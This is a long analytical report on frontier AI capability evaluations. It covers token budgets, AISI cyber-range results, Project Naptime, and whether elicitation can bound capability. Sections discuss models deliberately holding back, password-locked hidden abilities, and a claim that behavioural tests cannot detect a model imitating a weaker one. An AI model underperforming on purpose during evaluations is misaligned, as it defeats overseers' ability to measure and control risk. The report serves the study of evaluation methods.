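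If a model scores 60.0 per cent at 25 million tokens and 60.2 per cent at 50 million, its score grows by 0.2 / log₁₀ 2, or about 0.7 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so it has reached a plateau. If the model had scored 62.0 per cent at 50 million, the growth would be about 6.6 points per tenfold increase, and the score would still be rising.

The rule counts very small gains as growth. One point per tenfold increase is only 0.3 points over the last doubling. On the 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, two late successes out of 355 attempts are enough to keep a model from being classed as having plateaued. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so a single late success was enough. The label "still improving" can therefore describe a model that is improving quickly or one that had a couple of lucky runs.

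### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared their budgets with those that other evaluators typically use. Where published budgets varied, the table gives the top of the range. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that scores rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
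|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro had similar average gains, but Terminal-Bench's budget rose by only about a third. Adjusted for that, its scores were rising almost as fast as those on FrontierMath. All six models were still above the plateau threshold at 10 million tokens.

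Scores on SWE-Bench Pro levelled off only after the token budget was already generous. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25 per cent. Extra tokens most clearly made no difference on HealthBench, where scores barely moved over a 600-fold increase in the budget.

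The gains behind the two large averages differ widely between models. The reported spread around each average is 10 or 11 points, almost as large as the average gain. FrontierMath also has few tasks, which adds to the uncertainty, and newer models may have been trained on some of its public problems.

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most where a model can search, revise and check its own work. This would explain why hacking and mathematics benefit more than medical advice. An agent can test an attack by running it, but it can't test medical advice by observing whether a patient recovers.

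### What a flat curve leaves open

HealthBench scores hardly rose when McFadyen and colleagues gave a single attempt more tokens, but they rose when the same total was divided among ten separate attempts. The share of tasks with at least one good answer went from 50 to 78 per cent on HealthBench and from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. The other three benchmarks gained only 3 to 6 points.

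The HealthBench figure needs careful interpretation because "good" meant scoring above the median, and the best of ten answers will often beat the median by luck. McFadyen and colleagues did check that the gain did not come from an unreliable grader. Even so, anyone who saw only the first curve would have concluded that more computing did not help on this test.

Dividing the token budget among several attempts helps only if each attempt still has enough tokens to make progress. Ten attempts began to outperform one long attempt at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, and at between 23 and 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from fresh starts, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

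The curve on SWE-Bench Pro may also be flat because most attempts ended long before the budget ran out, so raising the limit from 16 to 30 million tokens could not help them. In the runs with feedback, 68.7 per cent succeeded, 31.0 per cent ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers, and only 0.3 per cent used all their tokens.

Those tokens might have helped with a different scaffold, as they did in the poetry experiment when the agent handed over to a fresh copy of itself. McFadyen and colleagues tested only one scaffold, and they warn that weak gains on a benchmark may come from their setup rather than from the task. A flat curve is good evidence that more tokens will not help the same scaffold, but much weaker evidence that they would not help a specialised agent team or a scaffold with better tools.

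### Telling the model whether it is right

Telling a model whether its answers were right made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Submitting repeated answers raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

Summaries and repeated submissions fit METR's standard for elicitation, but telling an agent that its answer is wrong gives it information about the task. McFadyen and colleagues had to remove the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because an agent with repeated tries could have found the right option by guessing.

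Whether evaluators should provide feedback depends on what a real attacker could learn without their help. A gang hacking a hospital finds out at once whether a password works or a file opens, so a test that withheld this information would understate the danger. An amateur trying to make a pathogen might need weeks of laboratory work to learn that one step of a plan was wrong, so a test that revealed the error immediately would give the model help it could not have in practice.

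Seeking feedback can also expose an attacker, since a failed login may alert a hospital's security staff. A wrong answer in a benchmark only uses up tokens. In the study's hacking tests, models learned when they had completed a task but got no hints about partial progress, which is fairly close to what a real intruder would see.

### The Last Ones and later hacking tests

For years, token limits mattered little in hacking tests. Models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly just cost more. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the security company Irregular, found that models released from November 2025 could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

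Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. At that rate, a further 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues applied their rule for detecting a plateau to the larger set of hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

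The separate tasks test one skill at a time, whereas The Last Ones requires a model to link 32 steps, from exploring a network of about 20 machines to stealing data from a protected database. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. They tested seven models and saw no plateau in performance as the computing budget grew.

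No model completed the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators who counted only complete attacks and stopped at 20 million tokens would have seen a success rate of zero at both 10 and 20 million. Under the plateau rule, they would have wrongly concluded that performance had levelled off, just before the first successes became possible. Counting completed steps, as UK AISI also does, gives some warning that a model is getting closer to completing the attack.

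Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, with 100 million tokens for each, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the token limit, and the Institute expected it to do better with more tokens.

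The Institute then tested a newer version of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The difference between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the first successes on Cooling Tower are harder to explain that way.

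It is less clear whether the newer version would have gained from a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that the average number of steps it completed leveled off before 100 million tokens, at a high number but short of the full set. That finding rests on five attempts at a single simulation. The networks were also easy targets in some respects, since they had no active defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

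In December 2026, UK AISI published results from a harder simulation called Zero Energy, whose network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took a median of 73.1 million tokens and 15.4 hours. At least half of those runs would therefore have counted as failures under the 50-million-token limit that UK AISI used for its separate hacking tasks.

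The test was easier because a router error gave both models more access at the start than the Institute had intended, and because nobody was defending the network. But the Institute thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results further, and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

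### Why fixed budgets hide more of what newer models can do

A small token budget cuts off long tasks first. UK AISI found that, across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's programming tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to finish a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Stopping runs early therefore lowers the score of a newer model that could have finished the long tasks, but not that of an older model that would have failed them anyway.

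Suppose a test has 50 short tasks that take 1 million tokens each and 50 long ones that take 20 million each. An older model can solve 40 of the short tasks and none of the long ones, while a newer model can solve 45 short and 35 long. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, they score 40 and 45 per cent and look nearly equal. If the limit is raised to 50 million, the older model still scores 40 per cent, but the newer one scores 80.

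UK AISI found this pattern in its estimates of time horizons. A time horizon here is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours.

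The budget also changes how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60 per cent steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the smaller budget, they would double about every two and a half months at the larger one.

McFadyen and colleagues ranked models by release date and by how steeply their scores rose once they had begun to succeed. How closely the two rankings agreed varied by the kind of task. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.94 on the hacking tasks, 0.60 on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

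A token limit cuts off less of a model's work when the model is more efficient. On four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. Mythos Preview solved all six of the Institute's longest separate hacking tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. The small budget therefore did not lower its score on those tasks, but they were too easy to show the limits of the model's ability.

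### The case for a fixed budget

Cost is the most obvious reason to limit a run. UK AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 for one model in one scaffold. A government institute or a large AI company can afford this, but testing more models and scaffolds multiplies the cost. Time can be a tighter limit, since GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours.

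Evaluators can save compute without giving every task the same small budget. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop, which continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. AISI is also working on predicting high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, and on finding what it calls minimum informative budgets by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks.

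A fixed budget also makes results comparable over time. UK AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its time horizons, though it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that the Institute can't calculate a horizon for them. A fixed limit is a sound way to track a trend, but not to show that a model falls below a capability threshold.

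Token prices don't restrict attackers much, which weakens the remaining argument, that attackers have limited budgets too. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at $46 and $1.19 for the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gang that expects a ransom from a hospital could afford many runs with any of these models. A low price doesn't guarantee results, however. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

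Irregular proposes measuring an attacker's cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a run of 10 million tokens costs $2 and succeeds once in 50 tries, for a cost per success of $100. If a run of 50 million tokens costs $10 and succeeds once in 4 tries, the cost per success falls to $40. If a run of 200 million tokens costs $40 and succeeds 3 times in 10, it rises to about $133. The cost per success falls at first because very short runs rarely succeed, and rises later because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

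UK AISI suggests looking for the budget where the average cost per success is lowest. That budget is a reasonable guide to what a gang would spend if it attacked many targets and could retry freely. But if a hospital locks intruders out after one attempt, the gang would do better to pay $40 for a 30 per cent chance of success than $10 for a 25 per cent chance, and a test at the $10 budget would understate the risk.

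Time and detection are probably more realistic limits than money. An attack that takes 15 hours gives a hospital's security staff 15 hours to notice it. To reflect this, evaluators could limit how many hours a model may take or how many alarms it may set off, rather than choosing a token limit and hoping it has the same effect.

Many evaluators do not state their budgets. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including company announcements, leaderboards and papers, that report results or methods for the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 42 gave no token limit.

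## Why the best score found is not an upper bound on capability

OpenAI writes in *GPT-5.6 August Updates* that it tests its models at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This is reasonable if "upper bound" means the highest score among the reasoning settings OpenAI offers. But that score can't be treated as the most anyone could get out of the models, because nobody can try every scaffold. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework also treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound.

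To show that a capability is absent, evaluators have to get from "we tried hard and it failed" to "it cannot". For the practice network and the criminal gang, the full argument would be:

1. The evaluators tried many setups, and the model never copied the file.
2. Those setups were at least as good as any the gang would try.
3. If the model could have succeeded in one of them, the tests would have revealed it.
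4. The model did not hold back.
5. The gang's tools, knowledge and access to the model will stay as they were when the evaluators ran the tests.
6. Therefore, the gang cannot use the model to attack the hospital.

The evaluators observe only the failures, and they rely on assumptions to get from those failures to the conclusion. If each of the four assumptions independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66 per cent. If one were false, the gang might still fail, but the hospital could no longer use this argument as a reason to expect it.

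The argument also assumes that the hospital is no easier to attack than the practice network. As *Declare and Justify* puts it, success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. An employee who opens an infected attachment could give the gang a way into the hospital that doesn't exist in a practice network without employees.

### Help that the rules exclude and attackers can supply

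Evaluators may leave out a setup because their own rules forbid it. METR, for example, rules out task-specific hints. This is a fair way to assess a model, but a gang using the model could still supply such hints.

In the earlier example, adding the default password from the manual raised successes from 0 to 12 out of 20. From the 20 failures alone, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate was below 14 per cent. That bound would be correct for the setup without the manual, but far too low for a gang that has read the manual.

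Evaluators can respond by running a second test with the help that the gang could find, but they then have to decide how much help to allow. Given a complete list of commands, almost any model would succeed every time, and so would a beginner typing them in by hand. An upper bound that allows unlimited help is therefore close to 100 per cent for nearly every model, which makes it useless to the hospital.

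It makes more sense to bound what the model adds, as a human uplift trial does. If a gang succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts with a manual alone and in 60 per cent with the manual and the model, the model adds 50 percentage points. If the gang succeeds in 60 per cent either way, the model adds nothing, even if it scores well on the evaluation.

Evaluators may also leave out a setup because they didn't think of it. Suppose one strategy in 100,000 makes a model succeed at a task it otherwise fails. A team that tries 1,000 strategies has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one that works. If a million users try one each, at least one of them will almost certainly find a strategy that works, and can then post it online.

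This comparison is somewhat unfair to the team, because skilled testers search better than random users, and most users have no interest in attacking hospitals. But users also build scaffolds for ordinary work, and a gang that does want to attack hospitals can use them.

### What 50 failures prove

Now suppose the evaluators test one setup 50 times, independently, and the model fails every time. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

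(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The bound is therefore about 6 per cent. A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

Fifty failed attempts can't rule out a success rate of 5.8 per cent, and a gang can try more than 50 times. At that rate, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.05², or 0.25 per cent, so the gang would almost certainly get in. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero.

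| Failures in a row | 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

To be 95 per cent confident that an attacker has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, evaluators need about 58 times as many runs as the attacker has attempts, and every run must fail. For a gang that makes 100 attempts, that means 5,841 runs. At $10 a run, the average for the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, those runs would cost about $58,000 for one model in one scaffold, while the gang's attempts would cost $1,000.

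These calculations require independent attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each shaped by the last, has run one trial rather than a hundred. Using similar tasks causes a milder version of the problem. If the 50 attempts are split into groups of 10 on similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they contain about as much information as 26 independent attempts.

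More importantly, as Kaur also notes, a success rate describes the whole test setup, not just the model. The 6 per cent bound therefore applies only to the setup that failed 50 times. Even another thousand runs with that scaffold wouldn't put a bound on the success rate with a different one.

Evaluators can still estimate how much a failure should lower their suspicion. Let q₁ be the chance that a full round of testing succeeds if the model has the ability, and q₀ the chance that it appears to succeed if the model lacks it. In Kaur's framework, n independent rounds that all fail multiply the odds that the model has the ability by

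[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose the evaluators initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has the ability, and their tests never report a false success. Let q₁ be the probability that the first round of testing reveals the ability if the model has it. If that round fails, the probability that the model has the ability falls to 9 per cent when q₁ is 90 per cent, but only to 44 per cent when q₁ is 20 per cent.

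Five failed rounds of the weaker procedure would bring the probability down to about 25 per cent if the rounds failed independently, but they probably wouldn't. If the scaffold lacks a tool that the model needs, all five rounds will fail for the same reason, and the last four will add almost no evidence.

A better procedure therefore usually helps more than extra repetitions. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators need large samples to measure average performance, but not to find the most that an agent can do.

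To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model they already know has the ability. If their procedure can't bring out the ability in that model, its failure with a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks the ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build these reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

To set an upper bound, a test also needs tasks that the model fails. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity reported that the best models could reliably do all but perhaps a dozen tasks in METR's time-horizon suite. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the confidence interval extended to 60 hours. The researcher expected that, at the current rate of progress,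 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models by mid-2027.

### Project Naptime

A weak testing procedure can miss much of what a model can do, as a case from 2024 shows. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests included finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. Meta's researchers concluded from the low scores that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

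Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received a program's source code and had to reply at once with an input that would exploit the flaw. It could not write out any reasoning, run the program or try again after an error.

Their own scaffold, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length and gave it the tools a human researcher would use: a code browser, Python, and a debugger that showed how the program responded to different inputs. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the scaffold automatically checked whether a proposed solution worked. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, on the buffer overflow tests, which require the model to exploit a common kind of memory error.

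| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Meta's paper gave GPT-4 Turbo a score of 0.05. With Naptime, the model reached 1.00, 20 times the published score, within ten attempts. Twenty attempts with the original prompt reached only 0.20, and all the solutions were partial. Repeating the original test would have given an evaluator more and more evidence for a bound that the same model could easily exceed in another scaffold.

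The scaffold barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that a model needs a certain level of skill to use the tools. The instructions partly held back Gemini 1.5 Flash because they never mentioned that it had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, the model's score after 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

The gains were smaller on a harder set of tests, in which the model had to make a program crash. Glazunov and Brand found that some of these programs had an unintended easy solution. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.12 with the original prompt and 0.55 with 20 attempts in Naptime. Some of the difference came from better crash detection, which alone raised the score with the original prompt from 0.12 to 0.26.

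Someone who believes in upper bounds could fairly object that Meta hardly tried to elicit capability in its test, so Naptime is evidence against careless tests but only weak evidence against careful ones. Few evaluators today would stop an agent from reasoning or running code. Glazunov and Brand also cautioned that these isolated puzzles were far from autonomous security research, and that models needed substantial progress before they would affect the team's daily work.

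Meta's researchers drew a general conclusion from their low scores, but nothing in those scores indicated that a better method could raise them. Even a careful test has this problem if it lacks a technique that someone discovers later.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Researchers can test whether a procedure would detect an ability by hiding one in a model and trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore full performance without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could see how much of the ability a method had missed.

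On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one group of problems also unlocked performance on other groups, and even abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password.

The results were worse without good demonstrations. Demonstrations from a weaker model, which were often wrong, left the locked models below their full performance however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning could still recover most of that performance if the poor demonstrations gave it a good enough starting point and the researchers could recognise a good answer.

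The best method also depends on the task. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting recovered hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered them on code. Evaluators who had seen their prompts work on multiple-choice questions would have had good reason to trust them on code, but would have underestimated the models' coding ability.

These experiments are the best available answer to the objection that elicitation might miss an ability. They show that evaluators with the right access and good demonstrations can often recover hidden abilities. But the researchers had good demonstrations because they chose tasks that people or stronger models could already do. Evaluators may have no demonstrations of an attack that nobody has invented yet. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning doesn't help estimate what a model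 would gain from tools or a scaffold, so a procedure could recover the hidden abilities in these experiments and still miss all the gains found with Naptime.

METR's final declaration is much weaker than an upper bound, because evaluators state only that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Suppose they can think of 100 untried strategies, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of a large improvement. They could honestly sign the declaration, since no single strategy is likely to work. Another team that tried all 100 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works.

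METR asks for so little because nobody could honestly declare that no better method exists. Requiring that declaration would either stop every release or encourage people to sign things they don't believe. The declaration METR does ask for is useful evidence of effort, as long as nobody reads it as an upper bound on capability.

### Models that hold back

A model can also hold back without anyone having locked it. Fine-tuning can correct refusals and many low-effort attempts, but deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves within a formal framework that no behavioural test can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. An argument that relies only on such tests therefore has to assume that the model is not holding back.

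### Whether any test can give an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that no amount of testing within the current approach can establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Their main reasons are that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a capability as well as possible, and that further training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could always turn failure into success.

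They cite Naptime as their main example but describe its results as the share of flaws that GPT-4 Turbo exploited. The figures are average scores that include partial credit. This error makes little difference to their argument, since the score still rose from 0.05 to 1.00.

Their other argument is that a model might have some of the skills needed for an attack and learn the rest during the task from a document in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every part of the attack could look safe, then succeed at every part after reading a good explanation. Evaluators would have to predict what the model could learn as well as test what it can already do.

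Joshua Clymer takes the opposite side in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. Clymer defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound, but limits the bound to a particular measure of harm and a particular deployment, which is a description of how people will use the model and with what access. Within those limits, Clymer distinguishes two tasks:

- Human-bounding elicitation sets a limit on what people could achieve by prompting, fine-tuning or building scaffolds for the model.
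- Generalization-bounding elicitation sets a limit on what the model itself might do if something it meets in deployment leads it to behave dangerously.

In both cases, evaluators replace something they can't test with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. For human attackers, the stand-in is a red team, a group of people who try to misuse the model. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists who would try to use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors fail, the terrorists should fail too.

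Evaluators can make this argument without knowing the model's true limit. They only have to compare two groups of people by their numbers, skills and resources. The hospital's evaluators might not know the best possible scaffold for attacking a network, but they could reasonably judge that their red team builds better scaffolds than a small gang does.

Barnett and Thiergart write that tests could assess misuse if evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs. They doubt that evaluators can match a state, whose abilities are secret. They also thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 missed important routes to harm.

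The two sides partly mean different things by "upper bound". Barnett and Thiergart are right that failure in tests doesn't limit what a model could do with any possible help. But, as Clymer rightly argues, a developer doesn't always need such a limit. To assess the risk to a hospital from a small gang, for example, the developer needs only a limit on what that gang could do with the model. A published claim that a model "cannot" carry out an attack easily confuses the two kinds of limit, because it usually doesn't say which attackers it covers.

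### When attackers improve after the test

Clymer's comparison holds for what he calls a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings don't change, but real deployments do. Clymer acknowledges that a red team can't stand in for everyone who will ever work on AI scaffolds, and a gang could download those people's work.

He proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of short fixed ones and repeating the tests as methods improve. The red team can use any better scaffold that is published, so it should stay ahead of attackers who rely on published work. A developer that controls access to the model can add safeguards or withdraw the model when a new test succeeds.

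This works only if the developer finds out in time. With tests every three months, a scaffold that appears the week after a test could be available to the gang for about 12 weeks before the red team tries it. Developers can shorten the delay by watching for new scaffolds and testing each one as soon as it appears, but they can't do this for a method that attackers keep to themselves.

Repeating the tests also stops working if the model's weights are published or stolen, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model or add safeguards when a test reveals a dangerous capability. Evaluators lose their main advantage over attackers, who can now remove refusals and fine-tune the model too. An upper bound for a model with public weights would have to cover every improvement that attackers might make for as long as people keep copies.

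Barnett and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that future models might depend less on scaffolds, which would make their abilities easier to elicit. Models that organise their own teams of helpers are a step in that direction. But in Starace's results, Claude Opus 4.7 gained up to 28 points from a change of scaffold and tools, which suggests that evaluators can't yet rely on models being less dependent on scaffolds.

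### Bounding the model's own behaviour

A red team is less useful when the danger comes from the model itself. Suppose a hospital uses the model to maintain its computer network, and some unusual input leads the model to break into machines on it. Evaluators would have no attacker whose skill they could compare with their own, so they would need to know how well the model could attack the network at its full capability.

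Clymer suggests testing a version of the model that behaves as badly as the deployed one plausibly could. Evaluators can prompt a version trained to be helpful without refusing, or fine-tune a copy to do the dangerous task as well as possible. The copy's score is an upper bound only if the training rewards the model for doing its best, removes whatever was holding it back, and produces improvements that carry over from the training tasks to the test.

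Each condition can fail. There may be too few good demonstrations because they are expensive. A human expert may also demonstrate a method that is wrong for the model. In RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training agents to copy people could make them worse. Clymer concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question, and recommends testing it on models with hidden abilities.

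Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about this case. They argue that a system acting on its own might use its abilities much better than evaluators can elicit them, and that nobody can fine-tune a model on examples of an attack that humans haven't discovered. *Declare and Justify* says that the assumption of adequate elicitation may be justifiable for misuse, but that it is currently unclear how anyone could justify it for an autonomous system.

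Their case is stronger here than for human attackers. Clymer's method could support an upper bound for skills that experts can demonstrate or grade well. For skills beyond the best human experts, the graders may not recognise a good answer, and testing the method on an ability hidden in a weaker model can't show whether it would work. As models pass human experts in more fields, a growing share of the important cases will involve such skills.

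### A formal proposal for mapping capability

Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proposes a mathematical way to bound capability from above and below. Liu represents what a system can do within a budget as a set of decision rules, each giving the probability of every action in every situation. The capability envelope consists of these rules and all mixtures of them.

Evaluators build an inner approximation of the system's envelope, the set of rules it can carry out, from the rules they have already got it to carry out. They build an outer approximation by testing how well the system can do at many goals and excluding any rule that would do better than the results allow. The true envelope lies between the two. If the two approximations nearly coincide, the system has little ability left to discover, which an upper bound requires.

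The proof for this depends on several assumptions:

- There is a fixed, finite list of situations and actions.
- The evaluators declare the budget in advance.
- For each goal, they find a way of running the system whose result is within a known distance, ε, of the best possible.
- They measure each result on new, independent tasks from a known distribution that includes every situation.

The disputed assumption about ε amounts to assuming that the elicitation gap is no larger than ε. The upper bound follows from that assumption, but the proof doesn't establish whether a planner or a missing document would have raised the score by more than ε.

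The number of tests is also a problem. For n situations and a actions, Liu shows that a precision of δ requires at most

(1 + 8R/δ)^(n(a − 1)) goals, where R = √(n(1 − 1/a))

With two situations, two actions and a δ of 0.1, the maximum number of tests needed is 6,561. With ten situations and five actions, it is about 10⁹⁴. Fewer tests may be enough in practice, but an attack on a network involves far more than ten situations.

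Liu also considers an endless list of situations. For a simple system with two possible actions, the worst-case error after m tests is half the probability of meeting a situation outside the m most common ones. If 1,000 situations account for 90 per cent of the work, 1,000 tests can reduce the error to 0.05. If every situation is new, the error stays at 0.5 however many tests the evaluators run.

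Even the small error of 0.05 would do little to reassure the hospital, because that figure is an average over ordinary use. A gang can look for the rare situation in which the model succeeds and use it every time.

The framework would be more useful if evaluators had separate evidence about ε. Models with hidden abilities could provide some, since researchers can measure how far an elicitation procedure falls short of the model's known performance. This measurement would apply only to abilities, tools and scaffolds similar to those in the experiment.

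## How decisions are made when capability cannot be bounded

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even when its evaluators can't say what the model might do in someone else's scaffold. It can leave room for error in the score, argue that the risk is low because the model failed the tests, keep testing after release, or apply stronger safeguards without proof that the model needs them. In practice, companies combine these approaches.

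### Safety margins

A developer must make some choices before it can base a decision on an evaluation score. In METR's example protocol, the developer decides how much risk to accept and uses threat models to estimate the lowest score at which an agent could plausibly cause a catastrophe. It then adjusts the measured score to allow for later improvements. As an example of a risk tolerance, METR gives a chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent over a company's lifetime, which may require keeping the risk from the next few increases in scale below 0.1 per cent.

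The size of the adjustment depends on what the developer wants to do. Before training a larger model, it has to allow for what that model could do. Before publishing a model's weights, it has to allow for the fine-tuning others might do.

Suppose a developer decides that any model with a horizon above 8 hours needs stronger safeguards. Its evaluators measure a horizon of 1.7 hours and assume that better scaffolds will eventually triple it.

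| Horizon used | Assumed gain | Adjusted horizon | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 hours (measured) | 3 times | 5.1 hours | Ordinary safeguards |
| 1.7 hours (measured) | 6 times | 10.2 hours | Stronger safeguards |
| 2.8 hours (top of the confidence interval) | 3 times | 8.4 hours | Stronger safeguards |

Doubling the assumed gain reverses the decision, although the model and its test results are the same. The last row shows that chance variation in the test can also use up the margin. METR advises evaluators who need 95 per cent confidence to repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below the threshold, or to treat the model as above it. Evaluators also have to correct for stopping early, because if they stop as soon as the results look safe, they will sometimes stop when the model has scored low by chance.

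There is little evidence for any particular margin. METR based its rough estimates on the GPT-4 experiment, whose results were too uncertain to distinguish a given margin from one twice as large. METR also wanted to learn how the horizon grows with training compute and elicitation effort, but in 2024 it had not confirmed that its score rises smoothly with compute.

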